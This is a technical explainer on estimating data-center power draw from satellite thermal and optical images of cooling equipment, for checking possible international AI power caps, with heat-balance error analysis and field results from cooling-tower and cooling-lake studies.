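# Estimating data-center electricity use from satellite thermal and cooling signatures

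## How a data center's electricity leaves it as heat

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest now train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a single site can draw a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a public database of such sites, compares that with the electricity use of about a million American homes. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, most of which leaves through outdoor machines that satellites can photograph and whose temperature they can measure. Can someone without a meter or access to the site use those images to tell how many megawatts it is using?

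Governments might want to know how much electricity data centers use if they ever agree to limit AI computing. They could set a power cap, which is a limit in megawatts on a single computing site or on all of a country's sites together. Chips need electricity to run, so a power cap also limits how many can run at once, though a fixed cap would allow more computing over time because newer chips do more per watt. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that some parties may see a strategic benefit in cheating, so governments will want ways to check on each other. Inspectors with meters would get the most accurate measurements, but only if the host lets them in, while satellites can observe a site without the host's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has its own team of satellite image analysts for nuclear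 safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites that team in recommending satellite images as one part of checking future AI agreements.

Scher and Thiergart themselves think that tracking chips and their supply chain will be more reliable than hunting for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whose 2024 assessment the Federation of American Scientists disputes in part, held that analysts can hardly extract power consumption or the number and type of chips from satellite images. Scher and Thiergart's doubts are mostly about finding hidden sites, and a method that does this poorly could still be useful for measuring known ones, which is mostly what Heim and Pilz question.

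### From the grid connection to the outdoor air

Power reaches a large site at high voltage, usually through a substation, where transformers step the voltage down. Some sites also generate their own power with gas turbines. The power then passes through switchgear, an uninterruptible power supply that bridges short outages, and distribution units that feed the rows of servers. Each of these components gives off heat in an amount that depends on the load (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024, *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*). The most common type of uninterruptible supply now delivers at least 95% of the power it receives. At 95% efficiency, it needs a little over 105 MW to deliver 100 MW, and the difference heats the electrical room.

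A server's power supply converts alternating current to direct current with an efficiency of up to about 92%, losing the rest as heat. The direct current powers the processors, memory and fans. None of these stores energy or does lasting mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity that computing equipment uses becomes heat, as ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency research organization, notes.

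Heat is much more concentrated in AI data centers than in ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that the processors in one current AI rack, a cabinet about two meters tall, use over 100 kilowatts, compared with around 10 in an ordinary data center. Blown air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant then leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which flows out of the computer hall. Many of these systems capture most of the heat, and ordinary air cooling removes the rest.

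The last step is heat rejection, the transfer of the facility's waste heat to outside air or water. This includes heat from the servers and from the electricity used by pumps, fans and refrigeration compressors. The total heat leaving a site is therefore close to the electricity entering it, although some of the heat escapes through walls and vents rather than through the cooling equipment.

### Facility power, IT power and PUE

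Facility power is all the electric power a site draws, including cooling and losses. IT power (for "information technology") is the part that reaches servers, storage and network equipment. The usual measure of the gap between them is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility energy over a period ÷ IT energy over the same period

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally calculated over a year, so that it covers both winter and summer. The Green Grid, an industry group, developed the measure, and ISO (2026), the international standards body, publishes the current definition. At a PUE of 1.0, every kilowatt-hour would reach the computers.

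Sizing a site from its equipment requires a slightly different ratio. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses peak PUE, which is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It tends to be a little higher than annual PUE because cooling draws the most power on hot days. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3 has 130 MW of facility power. The extra 30 MW runs the cooling and lights and covers electrical losses.

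Converting facility power to IT power is less certain. Suppose an observer knows that a site's facility power is 130 MW but does not know its peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. The first value gives an IT power of 108 MW and the second 93 MW. A cap on IT power would be subject to this extra uncertainty, unlike a cap on facility power.

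Published annual averages differ even more. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average PUE of 1.52 across the facilities in its yearly survey, or 1.36 when larger ones are given more weight, and describes 1.3 or lower as routine at new sites. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) gives a modeled 2024 average of 1.145 for facilities that house AI equipment. Applying an industry-wide average to a new AI campus would therefore underestimate its IT power.

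### What stands outdoors

Large sites mostly use one or more of three kinds of machine to reject heat.

An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that takes heat out of the site's water. Its compressor raises that heat to a higher temperature so that fans can shed it by pulling outside air across hot coils. The chiller works on hot days, but its compressor uses electricity. From above, it is a long box with a grid of small fans on top, and a site will have rows of these boxes beside its buildings or on their roofs. At Stargate Abilene, an OpenAI site in Texas, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each unit. Counting fans requires very sharp images, because a fan one meter across spans only about three pixels at 30 cm per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists considers chiller fans generally distinct only at finer resolution than that.

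A dry cooler is a simpler device that uses fans and a finned coil to cool liquid with outdoor air, without evaporating water. Because it has no compressor, it cannot cool the liquid below the outdoor air temperature, so it suits computers that tolerate warm coolant, as liquid-cooled servers increasingly do. Van Geet and Sickinger list standard equipment classes that accept supply water at up to 40 or 45 °C, which is hotter than summer air in most places. From above, a dry cooler looks much like an air-cooled chiller because both show rows of fans over coils and the chiller's compressor is out of view. An analyst may need a permit or a photograph from the ground to tell them apart.

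In a mechanical-draft cooling tower, fans pull air past warm water as it trickles down through a packing material that spreads it out. Part of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Most of the heat leaves as water vapor, so a tower can reject a lot of heat without getting very hot. In cold or damp weather, the vapor may condense into a visible plume. Towers are the easiest of the three to recognize because they have fewer and much larger fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and each fan spans about 18 pixels in a 30 cm image. The chillers that often work with cooling towers shed their heat to water instead of air and are generally indoors, so satellites can't be used to count them.

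Some sites combine these systems. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. NLR, an American energy laboratory, sends its computers' heat first to an advanced dry cooler when the weather permits, and only the remainder to cooling towers. The same amount of heat can therefore leave through different equipment in winter and summer, and an estimate based only on the towers would wrongly show the computers using less electricity in winter.

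This cooling equipment is hard to hide because it has to be open to the atmosphere, as Epoch AI points out. But Amazon's standard data center buildings show no obvious cooling fans from above, yet Epoch AI reports that one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects this design to become less workable as chips get denser. A site can also pipe some of its heat to neighboring buildings or discharge it into a river.

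### Capacity, draw and energy

Capacity is the most power a site's installed equipment can support. Draw is the power the site is using at a given moment. Energy is draw added up over time. People often quote any of the three as a data center's "power", and the differences are large.

The example site has a facility power capacity of 130 MW. If it ran at full capacity all year, it would use about 1.14 million megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites typically average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, the site would draw 78 to 104 MW on average and use about 680,000 to 910,000 megawatt-hours over the year. Smith and colleagues give a lower figure of around 50%, but they compare average use with the capacity of the grid connection, which operators request with generous margins for backup and maintenance. They warn that converting between annual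 energy and capacity is difficult without data on how the two relate, and that good data are scarce.

A data center's power draw depends heavily on what its computers are doing. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server still uses 20% of its rated power, that servers training new models are busy 80% of the time, and that servers answering users' requests will be busy only 20% of the time by 2030. If a busy server used its full rated power, the training servers would average 84% of their rating and the others 36%. The idle figure is based on measurements that Brookhaven National Laboratory reported, although some industry experts told the team that idle power in commercial AI data centers could be as high as 50% of the rating. The estimates of how often servers are busy come from conversations with industry experts, and there is little measured data to check them against. Even so,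 the power draw of two buildings with identical chips and chillers could plausibly differ by a factor of two.

An agreement would therefore have to state whether it limits capacity or power draw. Capacity is easier to check from outside because installing many chillers takes time, but a cap on capacity would count spare cooling units that rarely run. A cap on power draw would come closer to limiting the computing itself, but counting cooling units cannot show whether a site is complying.

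### Two kinds of satellite image

Optical images record reflected sunlight, and good commercial ones have pixels about 30 cm across. They show which machines a site has and how many, but not how fast the fans are turning, so they are mainly useful for estimating capacity.

Thermal infrared images record the radiation that surfaces emit because of their temperature, at wavelengths between about 3.5 and 14 micrometers. They can be taken day or night, and they may help measure power draw, since machines that are rejecting heat are usually warmer than machines that are switched off. They are less sharp than visible images because a telescope observing at 10 micrometers, about twenty times the wavelength of green light, must be about twenty times as wide to resolve the same detail as one observing green light. The US government's Landsat satellites have thermal pixels roughly 100 meters across,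 so a single pixel can blend a row of chillers with the roof and parking lot next to it. eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging* gives HotSat-1, a commercial satellite that SatVu launched in 2023, a resolution of 3.5 to 6.8 meters depending on the viewing angle, and the ability to detect temperature differences as small as 2 °C. Its successor, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 and also reaches 3.5 meters. More than 800 pixels of that size fit into one Landsat thermal pixel. They are small enough to separate one large cooling tower from the next, but too coarse to show the individual fans of a chiller.

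Calculating a surface's temperature from a thermal image requires its emissivity, the radiation it emits as a fraction of what an ideal emitter would give off at the same temperature. Water and most paints emit over 90% of the ideal, while bare aluminum can emit less than 10% and so looks much colder than it is. Clouds are a more serious limit because they block most of the thermal infrared as well as visible light. Revisit time, the interval between satellite passes over the same place, is also a limit. Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 together cover a given site once every eight days, while a data center's power draw can change within minutes.

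## What the heat balance says can be measured

A heat balance relates the temperatures in a thermal image to the megawatts needed to check a power cap. When a site is running steadily, the heat reaching the outdoor cooling equipment each second equals the heat the outgoing air carries away. That amount depends on how much warmer or damper the air becomes and how much air passes through. A thermal image can help estimate the warming, but it doesn't directly measure the airflow, which is usually harder to determine.

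### Dry coolers

A dry cooler warms air without adding moisture to it, so its heat balance is short:

heat rejected = air mass flow × specific heat of air × temperature rise

The air mass flow is how many kilograms of air pass through each second, and the temperature rise is the exhaust temperature minus the intake temperature. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by 1 °C. For air it is about 1.006 kilojoules, according to the property tables in *Psychrometrics*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers.

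Suppose a site rejects 100 MW through dry coolers, and the air leaves 15 °C warmer than it entered. Each kilogram of air then carries off about 15.1 kilojoules. Since 100 MW is 100,000 kilojoules per second, the fans must move about 6,600 kilograms of air every second. That air occupies about 5,800 cubic meters at an exhaust temperature of 35 °C. An observer who knows only the 15 °C rise can't tell this site from one that rejects 50 MW with half the airflow or 200 MW with twice as much. The same equation works for air-cooled chillers, whose exhaust also carries the heat from their compressors.

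Thermal cameras measure radiation, so it might seem that a satellite could avoid the airflow problem by adding up the heat that the equipment radiates. But very little of the heat leaves this way. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the radiation from a surface:

watts per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. With an emissivity of 0.95, a surface at 30 °C radiates about 455 watts per square meter and a surface at 20 °C about 398. So 5,000 square meters of equipment that is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings radiates an extra 0.29 MW, or about 0.3% of the site's 100 MW. Moving air takes nearly all the rest. (A plain roof with no fans is a different case, because radiation accounts for much more of its heat loss.)

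A thermal camera mostly records the fans, casings and coils that the exhaust air has warmed, because the air itself is nearly transparent at the wavelengths the camera uses. The observer must infer the exhaust temperature from those surfaces and get the airflow from another source.

### Wet towers

For a mechanical-draft cooling tower, the temperature rise alone would miss the heat that leaves as water vapor. Engineers use enthalpy instead, which is the heat content of the air together with its water vapor. ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers* describes the heat passing from water to air as proportional to the rise in the air's enthalpy:

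heat rejected = dry air mass flow × (enthalpy of exhaust − enthalpy of intake)

Both enthalpies are in kilojoules per kilogram of dry air, because the mass of dry air stays the same through the tower while the mass of vapor grows.

In this example, air enters at 20 °C and 50% relative humidity and leaves at 30 °C, saturated with water vapor. *Tables of Property Values for Moist Air* (Herrmann, Kretzschmar and Gatley, 2009) lists the enthalpy of the exhaust as 100.0 kilojoules per kilogram of dry air. The intake air has about 38.5, so each kilogram of dry air carries off about 61.5 kilojoules. Rejecting 100 MW takes about 1,600 kilograms of air per second, a quarter of what the dry cooler needed. This leaves out the heat that arrives with the water replacing what evaporates, which would change the answer by less than 3%.

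Only about a sixth of the 100 MW warms the air. The rest evaporates about 33 kilograms of water each second.

The weather therefore matters a lot. On a hot, dry day, the intake air might be at 35 °C and 20% relative humidity. If the exhaust is still saturated at 30 °C, the same airflow carries off 76 MW instead of 100 MW. The exhaust is also 5 °C cooler than the surrounding air, so a simple search for hot spots might miss a tower that is rejecting tens of megawatts of heat.

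The result is also sensitive to the exhaust temperature, because the amount of vapor air can hold rises steeply with temperature. If the true temperature is 30 °C, a reading of 31 °C raises the estimate by almost 9%, and a reading of 29 °C lowers it by a little over 8%. The calculation also assumes that the exhaust is saturated. ASHRAE notes that it may not be fully saturated at very light loads. At 95% relative humidity, the exhaust would carry about 6% less heat than the calculation gives.

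Even a perfect temperature reading would not show which of two towers rejects more heat. As ASHRAE explains, a tower always rejects the heat the site sends to it, and its size and the state of the intake air determine the temperature at which it does so. If a site added a second tower and split the same 100 MW between them, each could run cooler than the first did alone.

When a cooling tower serves chillers, the heat it releases also includes the electricity the chillers use. The traditional cooling-tower rating is based on a chiller sending 125 MW of heat to the tower for every 100 MW it removes from the building. Newer compressors add much less heat. Either way, the tower's heat is closer to facility power than to IT power.

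### From the image to the exhaust temperature

Both calculations took the exhaust temperature as known, but the temperature in the image can differ from it by several degrees, even after correction for the atmosphere between the tower and the satellite. In *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009) simulated how radiation leaves a tower and passes through its plume, and found that the tower's shape, its materials and the plume require corrections of about 1 to 9 °C. The plume usually accounts for a small part of the correction. In earlier simulations, Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2008) attributed errors of up to 1 °C to a local plume of water vapor.

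Fan blades are a larger problem because they reflect some of the cold sky. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes a US government model that uses such corrections, derived from 32,400 simulated combinations of conditions. In its example for one infrared camera, lowering the emissivity of the fan blades by 0.1 makes the tower appear about 1.1 °C colder. An analyst looking at a foreign site may not know what its fan blades are made of.

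The viewing angle also matters. A short cylinder called a shroud surrounds each fan, and at more than about 45° from vertical it typically hides the opening completely. The camera then records only the shroud and the deck, the tower's flat top, and Aleman and Garrett expect much larger errors. Some towers have open basins on the deck where the hot water arrives. A view of those gives the water's temperature directly, but not its flow rate, which an observer would also need for a heat balance on the water side.

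Coarse pixels add another error by averaging the equipment with its surroundings. ASTER, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, has thermal pixels 90 meters across, according to eoPortal, so each covers 8,100 square meters. If dry coolers at 35 °C filled a tenth of a pixel and roofs and gravel at 20 °C filled the rest, the whole pixel would appear to be at about 21.6 °C at a wavelength of 11 micrometers. It would appear only about 1.6 °C warmer than the roofs and gravel, although the coolers are 15 °C warmer.

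An observer who knows what share of the pixel the coolers fill can calculate their temperature from the pixel's average, but this magnifies small errors. If the background is 20 °C but the observer assumes 21 °C, the coolers seem to be at about 27 °C instead of 35 °C. With the intake air at 20 °C and the airflow known exactly, the power estimate would fall from 100 MW to about 45 MW. Roofs, gravel and asphalt can easily differ by more than 1 °C, especially after a sunny day, so a pixel this coarse is a poor basis for estimating power.

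Sharper images reduce the problem but don't remove it. A pixel 3.5 meters across could lie half over a fan opening at 30 °C and half over a deck at 22 °C, giving a reading of about 26 °C. Using that as the exhaust temperature would underestimate the wet tower's heat by about 31%. Aleman and Garrett's model allows for this by calculating how much of the opening, shroud and deck is in the camera's view, then searching for the water temperature that would produce the measured average.

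### How the errors combine

The table applies plausible, illustrative errors to the 100 MW examples. These are the errors that would remain after the analyst had corrected the image for the tower's shape, the plume and mixed pixels.

| Quantity | Assumed error | Effect on dry cooler estimate | Effect on wet tower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airflow | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Exhaust temperature | 1 °C | 6.7% | 8.5% |
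| Intake temperature | 1 °C | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Intake relative humidity | 10 percentage points | almost none | 6.1% |
| All four combined | | 22% | 23% |
| All except airflow | | 9% | 11% |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest one counts for much more than the others. For the wet tower, knowing the temperatures and humidity exactly would reduce the total error only from 23% to 20%, while knowing the airflow exactly would reduce it to 11%. With a 23% error, a wet tower rejecting 100 MW could easily appear to be rejecting 77 or 123 MW.

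Airflow is the main source of error only while the temperature errors are small. An error of 3 °C in the exhaust temperature would matter as much as the 20% airflow error for the dry cooler, and a little under 2.5 °C would be enough for the wet tower. The temperature error in an uncorrected image could easily be larger than either, since the corrections that Montanaro and colleagues calculated run up to 9 °C.

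Estimating intake temperature from a nearby weather station can also cause errors. ASHRAE warns that some of a tower's warm exhaust may drift back into its intake, particularly where several towers stand together. Dry coolers in long rows can have the same problem. If their intake air is 2 °C warmer than the air at the weather station, the observer will calculate a rise of 17 °C instead of 15 °C and overestimate the heat by 13%.

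Optical images show the fans but not the speed of the air. Aleman and Garrett use an exit speed of 5 meters per second for one of the towers they model. At that speed and in the mild weather of the earlier example, twelve tower fans, each 5.5 meters across like those on the Google building in Omaha, would carry off about 98 MW of heat. At 6 meters per second they would carry off about 117 MW, and a satellite image could look the same in both cases.

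Taking more images does little to fix this. Averaging ten images with independent temperature and humidity errors would reduce the wet tower's 11% error to about 3.5%. But an observer who has assumed the wrong airflow will probably repeat the mistake in every image, so averaging won't remove it.

Changes over time are easier to measure than absolute levels. If a dry cooler's fans keep turning at the same speed and its temperature rise drops from 15 °C to 12 °C, the site is rejecting about 20% less heat. The observer needs to know that the fan speed stayed the same, but not the speed itself or the airflow.

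### Fans that hold the temperature steady

Fan speed often changes with the load. Operators want the cooling water or coolant to return at a steady temperature, so they use variable-speed drives to slow the fans when there is less heat to remove. ASHRAE reports that most such drives can slow a motor to 10% of full speed or less, although some towers have their own limits below 25%. Airflow is roughly proportional to fan speed, so an observer who knows the fans but not their speed could be wrong about the airflow by a factor of four or more, and the 20% figure looks optimistic.

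Suppose the dry-cooled site's load halves, from 100 MW to 50 MW. If the fans keep running at the same speed, the air still flows at 6,600 kilograms per second and its temperature rise falls from 15 °C to 7.5 °C, a change that could be visible in a good thermal image. If the controls instead slow the fans to half speed, the airflow falls to 3,300 kilograms per second and the temperature rise stays at 15 °C, so the thermal image is the same even though the site is drawing half as much power.

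Real equipment will not follow this exactly. Slower air spends longer in the coil, and if the pumps keep the coolant flowing at full rate, the coolant will return from the computers cooler than before. Both affect the exhaust temperature, so some sign of the lower load may remain, but the temperature could change much less than the load.

Operators run their fans this way because it saves electricity. Fan power falls with roughly the cube of speed, so a fan at half speed uses about an eighth of its full power. ASHRAE compares two tower cells (sections with their own fans) at half speed with one cell at full speed and the other's fan off, and finds that the pair at half speed provides similar cooling for a quarter of the electricity. Spreading the load evenly over all the cells also means an observer can't use the number of warm cells as a clue to the load, as they could if the site switched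 off whole cells when its load fell.

Some towers run with their fans off while warm water keeps circulating. Only the air's buoyancy and the wind then move air through the tower, so much less passes through and each kilogram can leave warmer. In measurements that Aleman and Garrett used to check their model, the exhaust from one such tower cell averaged 7.3 °C warmer than the intake air with the fan off, while the water cooled by only 1.3 °C. With the fan on, the exhaust averaged 1.2 °C cooler than the intake air, and the water cooled by 3.6 °C. Weather may explain some of the difference, because the fan-off readings ran only from late September to December, while the fan-on readings began in July. But if the water flow was similar in both cases, the cell rejected more than twice as much heat with the fan on, even though its exhaust was cooler than the surrounding air.

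## Field experiments on cooling towers and cooling lakes

The errors in the previous section were calculated. Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in South Carolina, has tested similar estimates on real towers and lakes for more than two decades, using instruments on site to record the true values. It worked at power plants and at its own industrial towers rather than at data centers, but some of these sites had the same kind of mechanical-draft tower that data centers use.

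### A thermal satellite and five nuclear plants

The US Department of Energy funded the Multispectral Thermal Imager, a demonstration satellite of the early 2000s, partly to learn what detailed images could reveal about power-plant cooling systems. According to Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*, its pixels were 20 meters across in the thermal infrared and 5 meters in visible light. A tower fan 5.5 meters across, like those on the Google building in Omaha, would fill about 6% of one thermal pixel. The satellite was therefore much better suited to observing large bodies of warm water than individual fans.

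Savannah River took ground measurements at five nuclear power plants. Pilgrim in Massachusetts discharged its warm water into the ocean, and Turkey Point in Florida used a network of canals. Comanche Peak in Texas and H. B. Robinson in South Carolina had cooling lakes. Vogtle in Georgia had two natural-draft cooling towers, tall towers in which warm air rises without fans. The laboratory measured water temperatures at the first four plants and the temperature and humidity of the air inside the tower at Vogtle, along with the local weather. After about two years it had 10 to 33 clear images, apparently for each plant, or at most about one every three weeks.

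Garrett, Kurzeja and colleagues, in *Ground Truth Measurements Plan for the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI) Satellite*, describe how the team planned to estimate the heat a plant discharges from satellite images. For a plant that discharges warm water, the analyst combines the thermal image with a three-dimensional simulation of the lake or bay, the local weather and the shape of the water body to find how fast the warm water flows out, which the image alone can't show. The analyst then calculates the heat from the water's flow rate and temperature. For a cooling tower, the analyst simulates the air and the plume instead, and also needs the tower's specifications.

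A thermal camera viewing water records radiation from a surface layer less than a millimeter thick, which evaporation usually makes colder than the water underneath. The difference is typically 0.5 to 1 °C at sea but can reach 3 °C over heated water. Garrett and colleagues built a floating instrument to measure this difference and developed a correction, which they expected to leave an error of about 0.3 °C.

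Garrett's overview mostly reports where the warm water goes. At Pilgrim, a simulation reproduced one image in which the current carried the warm water straight offshore and another in which the water drifted past the plant's intake. This is a good test of the simulation, but it doesn't compare an estimate in megawatts with the plant's actual output. The team also used its ground measurements to help calibrate the images, so the match doesn't show how well the satellite would have worked at a plant where nobody could take such measurements.

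### Reading heat from the surface of a lake

The laboratory later tried a way of measuring a lake's heat loss that needs neither a flow simulation nor an accurately calibrated camera. As warm water loses heat to the air, the cooled surface water sinks and warmer water rises to replace it, leaving warm and cool patches on the surface. Conover and Saylor had found in a laboratory tank one meter long that heat loss per square meter rose linearly with the standard deviation of the surface temperature, which measures how much the patches differ.

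Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues, in *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, tested this at Robinson and Comanche Peak. They photographed the water from helicopters and from a 6-meter mast on a boat. For comparison, they calculated the heat loss from the water temperature and weather at the same spot. The boat images from both lakes, 1,175 in all, gave this line:

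heat loss in watts per square meter ≈ 2,320 × standard deviation in °C − 68

A standard deviation of 0.3 °C would correspond to a heat loss of about 630 watts per square meter. The fitted line explained 70% of the variation in heat loss (R² = 0.70).

Wind was the main difficulty, because it breaks the patches into smaller streaks. At Robinson, the line accounted for 34% of the variation before a correction for wind and 79% afterwards. But the team had set the strength of that correction using the Robinson data, so Comanche Peak is a fairer test. The corrected figure there was 59%. The team thinks stronger winds at Comanche Peak also made the images worse, through breaking waves and the boat's wake. The two lakes' lines have almost the same slope but different starting points. At a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the Robinson line gives about 21% more heat than the Comanche Peak line, so using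 the wrong lake's line would put an estimate off by about a fifth.

The method is harder to use from farther away because each pixel blends more neighboring patches, which lowers the measured contrast. By the team's formula, a camera at 150 meters records less than half the contrast it would at 6 meters. Satellite pixels several meters across would probably blur most of the pattern.

An observer would also have to separate the plant's heat from the lake's natural losses. Robinson's 1,800 MW of waste heat, averaged over its 9.2 square kilometers of lake, is about 196 watts per square meter. Unheated lakes also lose a lot of heat at night and after cold fronts. A data center that used a cooling pond would present the same problem, though most data centers have no pond.

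### CTTool: from a tower's temperature to its heat

Mechanical-draft towers are closer to the cooling equipment used at data centers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the US government, sponsored Aleman and Garrett's tower model, CTTool, to help estimate activity at suspected weapons sites. Towers at those sites often seemed to reject little heat for their size, and many ran for long periods with their fans off while warm water kept circulating. Few data existed for these conditions, so the agency paid for measurements at three groups of towers at the Savannah River Site in 2004 and 2005.

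When the image is sharp enough to show the fan opening, which engineers call the throat, the calculation has four steps:

1. The analyst measures the apparent temperature of the throat in the thermal image.
2. A correction converts this to the temperature inside the tower, allowing for the tower's shape and the plume.
3. The model starts from a guess at the temperature of the water entering the tower and calculates how warm the exhaust air would be. It then changes the guess until the calculated exhaust matches the corrected measurement.
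4. The changes in the temperature and moisture of the air, or in the temperature of the water, then give the heat rate.

The correction in step 2 comes from Montanaro's 2009 dissertation, *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*. Analysts had often treated the throat as a perfect emitter because radiation bounces around inside a cavity before it escapes. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2007) report in *Radiometric modeling of cavernous targets* that field experiments showed this assumption doesn't always give the right temperature. They modeled a Savannah River tower in detail and compared the results with infrared images taken from a helicopter.

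CTTool uses a simplified form of the correction with seven inputs. These are the temperature of the tower's outside surface, the emissivity of the fan blades, the effective sky temperature, the viewing angle, the air temperature, the dew point (the temperature at which the air's moisture would start to condense) and the length of plume in the line of sight. In Aleman and Garrett's example, the blades have an emissivity of 0.90, the air is at about 23 °C, the effective sky temperature is −9 °C and the camera looks down at 29° from vertical. According to the formula, the camera's reading would then be about 1.8 °C too cold for a view that includes the blades. Without the correction, the estimate for the 100 MW wet tower in the previous section would be about 15% too low.

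Step 3 depends on a model of the inside of the tower. In the most common design it covers, water runs down the packing as a thin film while air rises past it. The model divides the packing into horizontal slices (49 in one example) and calculates the evaporation and warming in each. With the fan on, the analyst has to supply the airflow, so the main problem from the previous section remains. With the fan off, the model calculates the airflow from the buoyancy of the warm air and, optionally, the wind.

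Aleman and Garrett checked the model by comparing how much the water cooled as it passed through a tower cell with how much the model predicted. If the water flow is constant, the heat rejected is nearly proportional to this cooling. The last two columns show the typical size of a single prediction's error, regardless of sign.

| Tower cell | Fan | Measured cooling | Modeled cooling | Average error | Error as share of measured cooling |
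|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area | on | 3.18 °C | 3.17 °C | 0.60 °C | 19% |
| H-Area | on | 3.55 °C | 2.99 °C | 0.77 °C | 22% |
| F-Area | off | 0.81 °C | 0.73 °C | 0.53 °C | 65% |
| H-Area | off | 1.31 °C | 1.30 °C | 0.69 °C | 53% |

The averages over each series were much more accurate than the single predictions. Three of the four were within about 10% of the measured value, and the fourth was 16% too low. But the agency most wanted to understand conditions with the fan off, when a single prediction was typically wrong by more than half the measured cooling.

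The percentage errors may be smaller for a busy tower, because these cells were rejecting very little heat. In one example with the fan off, the F-Area cell rejected only about 0.35 MW. If a heavily loaded tower cooled its water by 10 °C, an error of 0.7 °C would be only 7% of that drop, but nobody in these tests measured whether the error stays near 0.7 °C under heavy load.

More importantly, the percentages are too optimistic because the benchmark runs didn't use any thermal images. The model received the measured temperature of the incoming water, which step 3 is supposed to work out from the image. The tests therefore show how well the model describes the inside of a tower, but they leave out the errors in reading and correcting the throat temperature.

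Those errors could make a large difference. With the fan off in H-Area, the model overestimated the exhaust air temperature by about 2 °C on average, even though it predicted the average water cooling almost exactly. An analyst using the model to work backwards from a perfect measurement of the exhaust temperature would have had to assume cooler incoming water to match it, and so would have underestimated the heat.

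The model also has adjustable multipliers for heat transfer and friction. The example file for F-Area multiplies the friction in the packing by four, and the one for a different tower design multiplies heat transfer by 1.5. Engineers can fit these values to measurements from a tower, but an analyst looking at a foreign tower would have to guess them. The revised version of the model was much better than the old one with the fan off, but in H-Area with the fan on, its average error rose from 0.45 to 0.77 °C.

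### Estimating power from visible plumes

The size of the visible plume above a wet tower is another clue to how much heat the tower releases. More heat puts more vapor into the air, which tends to make the plume larger. An ordinary camera can photograph the plume.

*Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) describes six field studies that Savannah River carried out in support of the thermal satellite. The team filmed the plumes from the two natural-draft towers with camcorders at three angles and compared the plume volumes with those from a three-dimensional simulation. The camera volumes were typically 20 to 30% larger, and one was twice as large. These figures compare two estimates of plume size and don't measure the error in estimating the plant's power. The team expected the cameras to overestimate, probably because three views can't rule out all the empty space around a plume.

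The infrared results were more encouraging. As one reactor shut down during the studies, the highest temperature in infrared images of its plume clearly fell with its power. The change agreed with a calculation of the tower's energy and airflow. This is direct evidence that a thermal camera can follow changes in a plant's output, but the tower had no fans. Heat drives the air up such a tower, so less heat makes the air both cooler and slower. Variable-speed fans could hide much of such a change. The simulation was also less accurate in gusty wind and for small plumes, which it made several degrees too cold.

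Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images of Plumes*, calculated a cooling tower's thermal power from photographs of its plume. The tower, at a gas-fired power plant in the southeastern United States, had a row of twelve cells, each with a fan about 10 meters across. Eight ground cameras surrounded it. Software outlined the plume in each photograph, divided the space above the tower into small cubes, and removed every cube that any camera showed to be clear. The remaining cubes gave the plume's volume.

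The team then simulated a plume rising from the tower, mixing with drier air and evaporating. They raised the exhaust temperature until the simulated plume was as large as the real one, and used the heat this required as their estimate. They did this for 289 plumes, the largest of which was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest.

The average error of 6 to 12% given in their abstract is the error in the average over all the plumes. With weather data from eleven airports, the method gave an average of 343 MW, about 9% below the measured 378 MW. Single estimates were wrong by 103 MW on average, about 27% of the measured mean. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024), a later analysis of the same tower, reports errors of between 0.01% and 118% for single plumes.

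Humidity caused much of the difficulty. In damp air the droplets evaporate slowly, so a small amount of heat can make a large plume. Sobecki and colleagues found that a 1 °C error in the difference between air temperature and dew point changed the average power estimate by 17%. The choice of airports mattered for the same reason. The average estimate was 2% too low using six urban or military airports and 21% too low using five rural ones. The team doesn't know why the two groups differed, and could not have known which to trust without the plant's own records.

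Averaging many plumes reduces the random part of the error. The typical error was 4.5% when the team averaged 50 randomly chosen plumes and 2.4% when it averaged all 289. But 2.4% is close to the result from the six better airports. With the rural airports, averaging more plumes would presumably have moved the estimate toward a value that was 21% too low.

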